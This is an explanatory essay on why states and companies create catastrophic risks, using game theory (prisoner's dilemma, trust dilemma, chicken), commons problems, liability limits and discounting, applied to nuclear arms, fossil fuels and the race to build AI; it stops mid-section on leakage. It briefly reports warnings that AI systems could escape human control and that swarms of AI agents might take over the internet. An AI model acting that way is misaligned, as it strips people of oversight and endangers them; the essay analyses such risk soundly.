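# Why Actors Create Catastrophic Risk: Incentives, Strategy and the Race to Build AI

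## How rational choices can add up to a disaster no one wants

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm to much or all of humanity. A few such risks are natural, such as the impact of a large asteroid, but people create others, such as nuclear war, severe climate change and, in the view of many researchers, the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). States and companies create these dangers through deliberate choices to build weapons, sell fossil fuels or train AI models, yet many of them say they would rather avoid the danger. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose, explains much of why they create it anyway.

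Some of the people who helped create these risks also warned about them. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and Jerome Wiesner, a former White House science adviser, wrote that both sides in the arms race faced "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security" (quoted in Hardin, 1968, *Tragedy of the Commons*). John Browne, then chief executive of BP, said in a speech at Stanford University in May 1997 that the time to consider climate policy came before conclusive proof of the link with greenhouse gases, but BP went on selling oil. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and called for slower development. Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, agreed. Berkowitz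 (2026) reported both statements in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* and added that companies may not hold back if they are unsure that competitors will.

Some of these warnings may be partly self-serving. One venture capitalist read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. But the pattern does not depend on bad faith or stupidity. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished how well each person adapts to a social environment from how satisfactory an environment they create together. VoxEU's *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive* describes his best-known illustration, a checkerboard of pennies and dimes. Each coin stands for a person who cares about the mix of neighbours and moves if too few neighbours are of the same kind. Even when everyone would be content in a mixed area, these moves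 can sort the board into separate blocks.

### Rational actors and equilibrium

In game theory, a rational actor picks the option with the highest expected value, judged by its own goals and beliefs. The goals may be selfish and the beliefs may be wrong. To find an option's expected value, the actor multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad. If each is valued at −100 and everything else at zero, building has an expected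 value of −10 and holding back has an expected value of −20. A government with these beliefs and goals would therefore build, accepting a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival.

Different goals reverse the answer. When the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, discussed the possibility that the first test would destroy the atmosphere, he said that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Suppose a government values human extinction at −1,000 and defeat at −100, and expects China to keep control of whatever it builds. Building now then scores −100 and holding back scores −20, so holding back is the better choice.

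The simplest games treat a whole state or company as one actor with one set of goals, which is a large simplification. In a BBC article summarised by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, Luke Kemp blames secretive and unchecked power for nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies. On his account, a small group makes the decisions, and the outcomes it wants to avoid may differ from those everyone else wants to avoid.

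A dominant strategy is a choice that serves an actor best whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each actor, from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Schelling pointed out that the body of a hanged man is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, so calling an outcome an equilibrium does not mean that it is good.

### Three games with the same two choices

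Two players must each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will do. Racing might mean building more warheads, or training a stronger AI model with less time for safety tests. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and three different rankings produce three different games.

| Game | Both restrain | Racing alone | Both race | Restraining alone | Equilibria (without random choice) |
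|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both race |
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | One races and the other restrains |

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, racing yields 4 and restraint 3 if the rival restrains, while racing yields 2 and restraint 1 if the rival races. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for both players, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Each player can choose from its own ranking of the outcomes, without guessing what the rival will do or knowing what the rival wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out a game of this form at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two arrested robbers, each of whom does better by confessing.

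Players in this game can sincerely say that they would prefer to avoid the race, because each prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. But neither can choose between those two outcomes, since each controls only its own decision, and each would like it even better to race while the other holds back.

The **trust dilemma**, also called the stag hunt, goes back to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. In this game, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both players. A player who expects the other to show restraint does best by doing the same (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and one who expects the other to race does best by racing (2 rather than 1). Both restraining and both racing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

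How confident must a player be? Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint. Then:

- restraint has an expected value of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2. If *p* is lower, even a player that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will race, only because it doubts that the other player will show restraint.

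The figure of one half depends on treating the ranks as amounts. Let *a* be what a player gains by restraining instead of racing when the rival restrains, and *b* what it loses by restraining when the rival races. Restraining then has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the rival restrains is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). In the encyclopedia's version of the hunt, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, so *a* is 1, *b* is 3, and a hunter needs to be three-quarters sure that the partner will hunt stag too.

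In **Chicken**, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. A collision is the worst result for both. If the rival shows restraint, racing is better (4 against 3); if the rival races, restraint is better (2 against 1). In each equilibrium, one player races and the other gives way, and each wants to be the one that races. With these numbers, a player should race whenever it thinks the chance of the rival's restraint is above one half, which is the reverse of the rule in the trust dilemma.

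If the players can also choose at random, chicken has another equilibrium, in which each races half the time. Neither can do better by changing its odds, and they collide a quarter of the time. Rational play still leads quite often to the disaster both most want to avoid, because each would prefer that the other give way.

### Why the remedy depends on the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player races even when it is certain that its rival will hold back, so stopping the race requires changing the payoffs. Suppose an authority imposes a 1.5-point fine on any player that races. Racing alone then yields 2.5 and joint racing 0.5. Each player now does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so neither races. A weaker rule that fines only a player that races alone turns the game into a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint, at 3, now beats racing alone, at 2.5, but mutual racing, at 2, remains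 an equilibrium. Each player will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Repeated play can have a similar effect, because a player that races today may face a racing rival tomorrow.

Players can resolve a trust dilemma without changing the payoffs if each becomes confident that the others will hold back. They can gain that confidence through verification, which lets each party to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, or through a conditional promise, in which one side binds itself to restraint if the other does the same. Katzke and Futerman, who think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

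The threshold formula only partly supports this, because it does not include the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing. If restraining alone is worth −8 instead of 1, and the other payoffs in the table stay the same, that gap is unchanged but the required confidence rises from one half to ten-elevenths. A state that fears subjugation if it alone holds back may therefore demand very good verification, however much it dreads the race. Imperfect checks suffice if restraining alone is only slightly worse than mutual racing, or if racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint.

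Verification can backfire in a game of chicken, because proof that a rival will hold back gives an actor a reason to race. Each side is tempted to commit first, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other car. This works if only one driver does it, but if both do, they crash and die. Safer remedies are a settled rule about who gives way, or a smaller reward for refusing to give way.

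A large enough fine on racing would work in all three games, but no authority could reliably collect it from nuclear-armed states. Whether a weaker measure would work depends on the game, which is why people disagree about which game describes the AI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, calls it a prisoner's dilemma, but Katzke and Futerman reject that description. Which game applies depends on how a state ranks racing alone against mutual restraint. If it expects to control the system it builds first, racing alone looks best and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it thinks that even a lone winner would run a serious risk of losing control or provoking a war, mutual restraint looks better and the obstacle is a lack of trust.

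The dilemma disappears under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions about controlling AI. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast on AI is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. If racing is worse than restraint whatever the rival does, a state that races is making a mistake, and better information is the remedy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines these positions in one model. In this model, as losing control becomes more harmful, two states can move from a race to a trust dilemma, and then to a pause that each prefers out of self-interest.

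It is seldom obvious which game a real situation matches. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model, GPT-5.1, match 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks with six standard games. The model judged that 604 entries involved real strategic interaction and that, on average, about three of the six games plausibly fitted each one. The researchers had asked for inclusive matching, which probably inflated that average. Still, two governments could look at the same facts and think they are in different games. One might then offer inspections to a rival that only a penalty would stop.

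### Many players and the commons

Fossil fuels involve billions of users and many sellers, so a two-player table describes them poorly. The standard example for such cases is the pasture in Hardin's 1968 article, from the section headed *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*. Hardin took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. In it, herdsmen graze their animals on a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing.

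Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and each extra animal brings its owner 1 unit of benefit but does 3 units of damage, shared equally among all ten. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.3, so he is better off adding the animal whatever the others do. But if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 3, for a net loss of 2. Economists call the damage that falls on the other nine an externality. A herdsman who keeps adding animals while benefiting from his neighbours' restraint is free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes one difference from a strict prisoner's dilemma, which is that total benefit is highest when some grazing continues, since an empty pasture feeds nobody. The aim is therefore to limit grazing, which leaves the herdsmen to argue over each one's share.

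The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades showing that Hardin's conclusion, that freedom in a commons brings ruin to all, is often false. Real herdsmen and fishers can talk to one another and make rules, unlike the prisoners in their separate cells. Edella Schlager, a colleague of Ostrom's, compared 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear boundaries around the resource and its users, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start low and rise with repeated offences. In laboratory versions of the commons, players who could not communicate overused the resource even more than theory predicted, and letting them talk reduced the overuse.

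Ostrom acknowledged that Hardin's prediction holds fairly well where people do not know one another, cannot communicate effectively, and so cannot develop agreements and sanctions. She counted the global atmosphere as a common-pool resource, along with fisheries and forests. But while fishers who share a bay can see what others catch and keep outsiders away, no one can exclude a country from the atmosphere.

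## Who gains from a dangerous activity and who bears the loss

A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture does certain damage, whereas most catastrophic risks involve harm that may never happen. The same arithmetic applies to both once the harm is weighted by its probability. Suppose an activity brings an actor a benefit *b*. With probability *p* it also causes a harm of size *H*, and the actor bears a share *s* of that harm. An actor that cares only about its own results goes ahead when

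*b* > *s* × *p* × *H*

People as a group bear the whole harm and enjoy the whole benefit *B*, including whatever customers and employees gain. Together they would want the activity only if

*B* > *p* × *H*

Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion from a new technology and its customers would gain another $3 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the total benefit, so people as a whole would be better off without the technology. But if the company would bear only 1% of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if its share of the damage were above 20%. This result doesn't depend on competition, and a monopoly would make the same choice.

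An actor's choice depends on its share of the benefit as well as its share of the harm, so a small share of the harm is not enough by itself to cause the problem. An actor that receives a share *t* of the total benefit goes ahead when *tB* > *spH*. When *t* equals *s*, this is the same as the condition for the whole group, and a selfish actor makes the choice that is best for the group. The company in the example receives 40% of the benefit and bears 1% of the harm, so it would go ahead even if the expected harm were 39 times the total benefit.

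### What shrinks the actor's share

Harm to outsiders is the simplest case. A country with 4% of the world's people bears roughly 4% of a loss that falls evenly on everyone alive, and a smaller share if much of the loss falls on people not yet born.

Courts can in principle make whoever causes an accident bear the whole loss. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this works badly for very large harms. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they cannot pay more. Companies are in the same position, since limited liability lets victims claim the company's assets but not the shareholders' savings. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. If the worst accident would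 cost $5 billion, the utility would bear at most 2% of it.

The cap affects safety spending as well as the decision to build. Suppose a safety measure costing $800,000 would cut the chance of that accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce expected losses by $25 million, but the utility's own expected payment by only $500,000. Under strict liability, which makes an injurer pay however careful it was, the utility would therefore reject the measure. Under a negligence rule, an injurer that took proper care owes nothing, so the utility would buy the measure to avoid its whole expected payment of $1 million. Shavell concluded that the problem is less severe under negligence for this reason. But if the measure cost $10 million, the utility would refuse it under either rule, even though society would still gain from it. Negligence also does little to discourage the activity itself, since a careful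 company pays nothing for the accidents it still causes.

Insurance could close the gap if insurers had to cover the full loss and so charged for the full risk, but people who could not pay for that loss themselves have less reason to buy full cover. The person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never otherwise have paid. In Shavell's model, injurers who are indifferent to risk buy no insurance if their assets fall short of the possible harm. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can improve decisions but may also shut out poorer firms whose activity is worthwhile. Compulsory insurance can even weaken the motive to take care if the insurer cannot observe precautions, such as how well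 a utility trains its reactor operators. No such rule could cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

Delay has a similar effect. Discounting means giving future gains and losses less weight than present ones, and some of it is reasonable, since money invested today can grow. But the rate matters a great deal. A government that discounts at 2% a year counts a loss of $1 trillion in 50 years as about $370 billion today. A company whose investors demand 10% a year counts it as about $8.5 billion, even before leaving out the part of the loss that falls on others.

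Short terms of office have much the same effect. If a policy carries a 0.5% chance of disaster a year, the chance over 40 years is about 18%. A president with four years left has about a 2% chance of being in office when it happens, while cheap fuel or a military lead may bring rewards before the next election. The office itself gives leaders little reason to look further ahead, though those who care about their reputation or their country's future will.

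### When the decision-maker would die too

A person who would die in the disaster has a strong reason to be careful, but a purely self-interested person counts only their own death. To them, a 10% chance of human extinction is as bad as a 10% chance of dying alone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) values the life of a 40-year-old American at around $10 million. At that rate, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of $100,000 for the person deciding. If every life had the same value, the expected loss for the eight billion people now alive would be $800 trillion.

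Jones mainly asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth if everyone counted equally. In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% figure for illustration. A planner who wants to maximise everyone's expected well-being must decide how many years to run the AI.

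The rule that follows is to continue as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. At the start, then, another year of AI has an expected cost of 6% of a year's consumption and a benefit of 10%, and the planner goes ahead. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. The planner stops when it reaches 10.

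How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists often describe with a number, *γ*. With logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. With *γ* = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4% risk. With *γ* = 3, the planner accepts 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected cost of the first year is already 12%, and the planner never starts, whatever the value of *γ*.

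Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, everyone may die at once, but if they survive, consumption grows much faster and people perhaps live longer. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which the planner would still use the AI.

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
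|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The first row differs from the other two because well-being has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* = 2, the well-being of an average American today is 6 on the model's scale, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway (after discounting), so the gamble could add little. The ceiling does not limit the gain from longer life. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, so people would be risking years of life to gain more of them.

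Giving more weight to the future can make the planner either more or less cautious. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. Jones acknowledged that many people think extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Treating it as worse would lower all these figures. He left out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

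A planner acting for everyone would accept these risks, so they do not come from pushing losses onto others. Population size cancels out in the first model because each person gets an equal share of the growth and the danger. The problem described earlier begins when the decision-maker expects much more than an equal share of the gain.

Even so, money alone is a poor explanation for why a rich founder would risk death. Jones noted that rich people should be less willing to take such gambles. With *γ* = 2, someone who consumes 100 times the average is so close to the ceiling on utility that even infinite wealth would justify no more than a 0.14% chance of dying. A founder who accepts a higher risk may want something else, such as status or a longer life, have an unusual appetite for risk, or expect the danger to exist anyway.

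### Why the larger group often loses

If a dangerous activity harms the public more than it benefits its owners, the public could in principle vote to stop it or pay the owners to give it up. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such efforts often fail. Everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign, including those who did nothing for it, so each member is tempted to free ride. The temptation is strongest in large groups, where one person's effort makes almost no difference and earns them only a tiny share of the benefit. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign alone.

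Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and save 100 million people $100 each. The public would gain $10 billion, twice what the companies would lose, so the rule is worth having. But each company could profit from spending $100 million on lobbying if this raised the chance of defeating the rule by more than ten percentage points. A citizen has at most $100 to gain, and one more letter to a politician will hardly change the outcome. Future generations may have the most at stake, but they cannot lobby.

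Olson's argument explains how a policy that harms most people can survive in a democracy without most people supporting it, even though large groups do sometimes organise. Trade unions have done so by making membership compulsory or offering benefits only to members, and some people join campaigns because they think it is right.

### Do a few powerful groups create the danger?

Luke Kemp, the CSER researcher whose BBC article blamed secretive and unchecked power, goes further than Olson. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), he described the ecological crisis as largely "public risks and private benefits" and wrote that powerful producers have played a leading part in blocking society's response to every man-made catastrophic hazard. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. In an interview about the book (Parr, 2025,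 *History is best told as a story of organized crime*), Kemp called the groups behind nuclear weapons, climate change and AI "agents of doom" and said these threats do not come from human nature or from humanity as a whole.

Kemp also thinks these groups reward narcissists, psychopaths and manipulators. His evidence in the interview is weak, because it is his own reading of three heads of state. But the thesis does not depend on this claim, since the company in the example above would go ahead even under an ordinary chief executive.

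The thesis is easiest to test on fossil fuels, because good data exist. The Carbon Majors database traces emissions to the companies that produced the fuel or cement. According to InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, 32 companies accounted for more than half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2024, down from 38 companies five years earlier. The 166 active producers in the database accounted for 80%.

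This is strong evidence that production is concentrated, but weaker evidence about responsibility. Nearly 90% of the emissions in the database come from burning the products after sale, in cars, power stations and factories that billions of people rely on. The largest producer, Saudi Aramco, accounts for only about 4% of the world total, and the five largest investor-owned companies, including ExxonMobil and Shell, together account for 5.5%. Of the top 20 producers, 16 are state-owned. Kemp's thesis can include state companies, since governments can be secretive and unchecked too. But these companies' revenue may also pay for schools and fuel subsidies, which spreads the benefit more widely than dividends do.

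Kemp has a better argument against the view that whole countries are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma over climate change. A country that cuts its fossil fuel use also gets cleaner air and other benefits for itself. He cites an estimate that the health costs of coal power in the United States are between 0.8 and 5.6 times the value it adds to the economy. Over most of that range, the country would gain by closing its coal plants even if no other country did the same. If it keeps them open, part of the reason must be who gains and who loses inside the country, as Olson's argument would suggest.

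Nuclear weapons fit the thesis more closely. Only nine states have them, and very few people in each decide how many to build or when to use them. But those states contain close to half the world's population, and many of their citizens believe the weapons protect them. In July 2025 Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, said frontier AI had "maybe five top players". A handful of executives and investors decide which model these companies train next and how long they test it. Customers affect how much money the companies have but don't make those decisions, so AI supports Kemp's argument better than oil does.

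### What if someone else would do it anyway?

Even when a few companies make the decisions, their leaders may have little freedom to choose differently. A chief executive who gives up a profitable but dangerous product may lose the job to someone who will sell it, and a company that stops selling it may lose its customers to a rival. The oil industry makes a version of this argument when it points to demand. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, said in January 2026 that people would want its product for many decades, as Inside Climate News reported in *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*.

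The condition from the start of this section can include replacement. Let *r* be the fraction of the danger that rivals would restore if the actor held back. Abstaining then spares the actor only *s*(1 − *r*)*pH*, so it goes ahead when

*b* > *s* × (1 − *r*) × *p* × *H*

A state might stand to gain $2 billion from a dangerous activity but suffer all $10 billion of the expected harm, whoever carried it out. If nobody would replace it, the state would hold back. If rivals would create 90% of the danger anyway, holding back would save it only $1 billion, less than the gain it would give up, so it would go ahead. A founder who fears dying in an AI disaster faces the same calculation. Legal liability works differently because a company that abstains owes nothing for accidents its rivals cause. Full liability would therefore still discourage the company from going ahead, provided it could pay the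 damages.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, believes that *r* is high in AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that if Anthropic pulled out, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his worries left the field. This is a convenient belief for someone in his position, and he offered no measurement to support it. He also said that too many leaders of AI companies do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. If he is right, Kemp is partly right about motives, and the case that rivals would replace a company that pulled out is also strong.

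Kemp accepts that competition plays a role. In a Stanford course on human extinction, he described the nuclear arms race as a "feedback loop" in which one side's stockpile prompts the other to build more (Stanford, 2026). He disagrees with the competition account mainly about whether people outside these groups would make the same choices. He suggests having citizens' juries make such decisions, and is sure that a jury would have stopped the oil companies from hiding what they knew about climate change. That seems likely, but hiding research is an easy case. A harder test would be to give a jury the same information as an AI company's board, including what the company's rivals are doing, and ask the jury whether to train the next model. If juries regularly refused where boards went ahead, this would suggest that private gain drives the boards' decisions, while competition would be the better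 explanation if juries made the same choice as boards.

Another test is whether total output falls when one producer cuts back. In 2024, 57% of the investor-owned companies in the Carbon Majors database reduced their emissions, but 54% of the state-owned ones increased theirs, and the total rose by 0.8%. This is what one would expect if some producers replaced others, but it does not prove that they did, because demand was also growing and a company can lower its emissions figure by selling an oilfield.

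The most revealing evidence of leaders' motives is how they respond to a rule that would also bind their rivals. Someone who races only because of competition should welcome such a rule if it is enforceable, while someone who profits from the activity will resist it. At the UN climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and other large producers blocked it. Inside Climate News reported that countries opposed to the roadmap controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters. This favours Kemp's account only moderately, because a roadmap is not an enforceable limit and an exporter might have doubted that its competitors would follow it.

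## Why fossil fuel production continues despite known harm

Global warming is a by-product of ordinary sales. An oil company earns money when drivers, airlines and factories buy its fuel, and it would earn the same money if carbon dioxide were harmless. It is also not in a race against rivals. Even a monopoly would sell oil, though probably less of it, because it could raise the price by holding some back.

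### What a barrel costs, and whom

Economists measure the harm with the social cost of carbon, the present value of all the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does around the world. Analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran linked models of the economy and the climate 10,000 times, with and without a small extra pulse of emissions. They discounted the difference in damage back to the year of the emissions and averaged the results. *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Prest, 2026) gives the EPA's central estimate for a tonne emitted in 2030 as $230 in 2020 dollars, at a discount rate of about 2%. The estimate is $144 at 2.5% and $384 at 1.5%. All three estimates leave out wildfires, most extreme weather and the loss of species, so they are probably too low.

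The EPA withdrew these estimates in March 2025, but several US states still use them, and Canada and Germany have adopted the method in some form. Britain's official figure of £273 a tonne for 2025 is not comparable. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) explains that the figure reflects the cost of cutting emissions enough to meet the country's legal targets, not the damage emissions do.

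*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the models behind this kind of estimate put the harm to the United States alone at $21 to $24 a tonne. Combining studies of temperature and economic growth with estimates of deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke gives $46 to $99 instead. The lower range is the fairer one to compare with the $230, because it comes from the same kind of model, and it puts the American share at about a tenth.

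Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose a producer makes $20 profit on each barrel, and its owners and employees make up one in every 10,000 people alive and bear a proportional share of the harm.

| Whose losses count | Harm per tonne | Harm per barrel | $20 profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The producer's owners and employees | 2 cents | 1 cent | $19.99 |
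| The United States (lower range) | $21–24 | $9–10 | $10 to $11 |
| The United States (higher range) | $46–99 | $20–43 | $0 to −$23 |
| The world | $230 | $99 | −$79 |

The producer sells the barrel of oil. An American government that cared only about Americans would allow the sale under the lower estimates of the harm, but not under most of the higher ones, provided that no other producer replaced the lost supply.

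The table leaves out the buyer's gain, which is small for the last barrel sold because that barrel is worth little more to its buyer than the price. Other barrels, such as those that fuel ambulances and tractors, are worth far more. The figures therefore support selling less oil at a higher price, but they do not show that the world would gain from stopping all sales tomorrow.

### What ExxonMobil knew

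ExxonMobil kept selling fossil fuels after its own scientists had projected global warming, so ignorance of the harm does not explain its behaviour. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists for forecasts of global temperature. They found 16 projections in 12 documents dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that Exxon scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic partners.

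The researchers digitised the graphs and compared each projected trend with the warming that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trends included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed, and 12 passed after an adjustment for the difference between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. If each graph or table counts only once, however many scenarios it contains, ten of 12 passed without the adjustment. The study's headline range of 63% to 83% comes from the two unadjusted results.

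Vague forecasts pass a test like this more easily, because a wide margin of error is more likely to include the truth. Supran and his co-authors therefore also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The projections in Exxon's documents scored 67% on average, and 18 projections by academic and government scientists scored 69%. The forecasts that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. The average warming projected in Exxon's documents was 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in the independent projections.

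In public, the company said something different. An internal memo from 1988 described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven" models or on speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that "we do not really know" how a carbon dioxide level of 600 parts per million would differ from one of 450. Exxon staff had projected in 1982 that the temperature difference would be 1.3°C.

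ExxonMobil responded to the study by saying that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The company had won a fraud case in New York in 2019, but that case concerned what it told investors about how it accounted for climate costs. There are stronger reasons to be cautious about the study. Two of the three researchers behind the study have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon did not keep its science secret. The forecasts show what its scientists reported but do not prove what each executive believed. Still, managers circulated the 1982 projection widely inside the company, and it is hard to see how the staff's work could have given Raymond or Tillerson grounds to call the models worthless.

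Knowing about the harm did not change the producer's own loss, which is still a cent a barrel (first row of the table). But it did give Exxon early notice that governments might one day restrict its product. Between 1982 and 2005, five Exxon studies looked at how much more carbon the world could emit while keeping warming or carbon dioxide levels within a limit. Supran and colleagues found no sign that Exxon told investors about this constraint, which put the value of its reserves in doubt.

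### Why owners will pay for delay

An oilfield is worth only what its owner can expect to sell from it. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that speed up climate change, such as coal plants, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal houses. They count labour as an asset too, so a miner and a mining company can be on the same side. They call these politics existential because either group may lose everything it has.

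Owners of the first kind can benefit from delaying climate policy, even if they never defeat it. Suppose a coal plant earns $100 million a year above its running costs and could operate for another 20 years. At a discount rate of 8%, those earnings are worth about $980 million today. If a government planned to close the plant at once, a ten-year delay would save the owner about $670 million, more than two-thirds of that value. A $50 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of that delay by eight percentage points. Casting doubt on climate science is a good way to seek delay, because voters who think the science is unsettled have a reason to wait.

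Past investment also keeps plants running, even without lobbying. Suppose electricity from a new solar farm with batteries costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and electricity from a new coal plant costs 7 cents, of which 3 cents is for fuel and staff. Anyone building today would choose solar. But someone who already owns a coal plant has paid for its construction, so they compare 5 cents with 3 and keep it running. This is usually called carbon lock-in, and it also affects pipelines, petrol stations and workers' skills. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2019 that existing power plants, factories, vehicles and boilers would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their normal lifetimes, more than the world could emit and still have a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

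Owners of assets threatened by climate change have reason to oppose fossil fuel producers, but many of their losses lie decades away, and few of them know whose house will flood. Colgan and colleagues think obstruction by the owners of polluting assets has been a large barrier to effective policy so far. If they are right that owners fight to protect their assets, homeowners and insurers can be expected to fight harder as the damage reaches them.

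### Two ways in which restraint comes undone

When one producer cuts its output, the price rises and others pump more. Economists call this leakage, and its size depends on how strongly sellers and buyers react to the price. Suppose that for every 1% rise in price, other producers raise output by *S*% and buyers cut consumption by *D*%. The price then rises until the two responses together make up for the missing oil, so the fraction that other producers replace is roughly

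*r* = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

This is the same *r* as in the earlier condition for going ahead when rivals would restore part of the danger. Other producers replace half of the missing oil if *S* and *D* are equal, and two-thirds if sellers respond twice as strongly as buyers.

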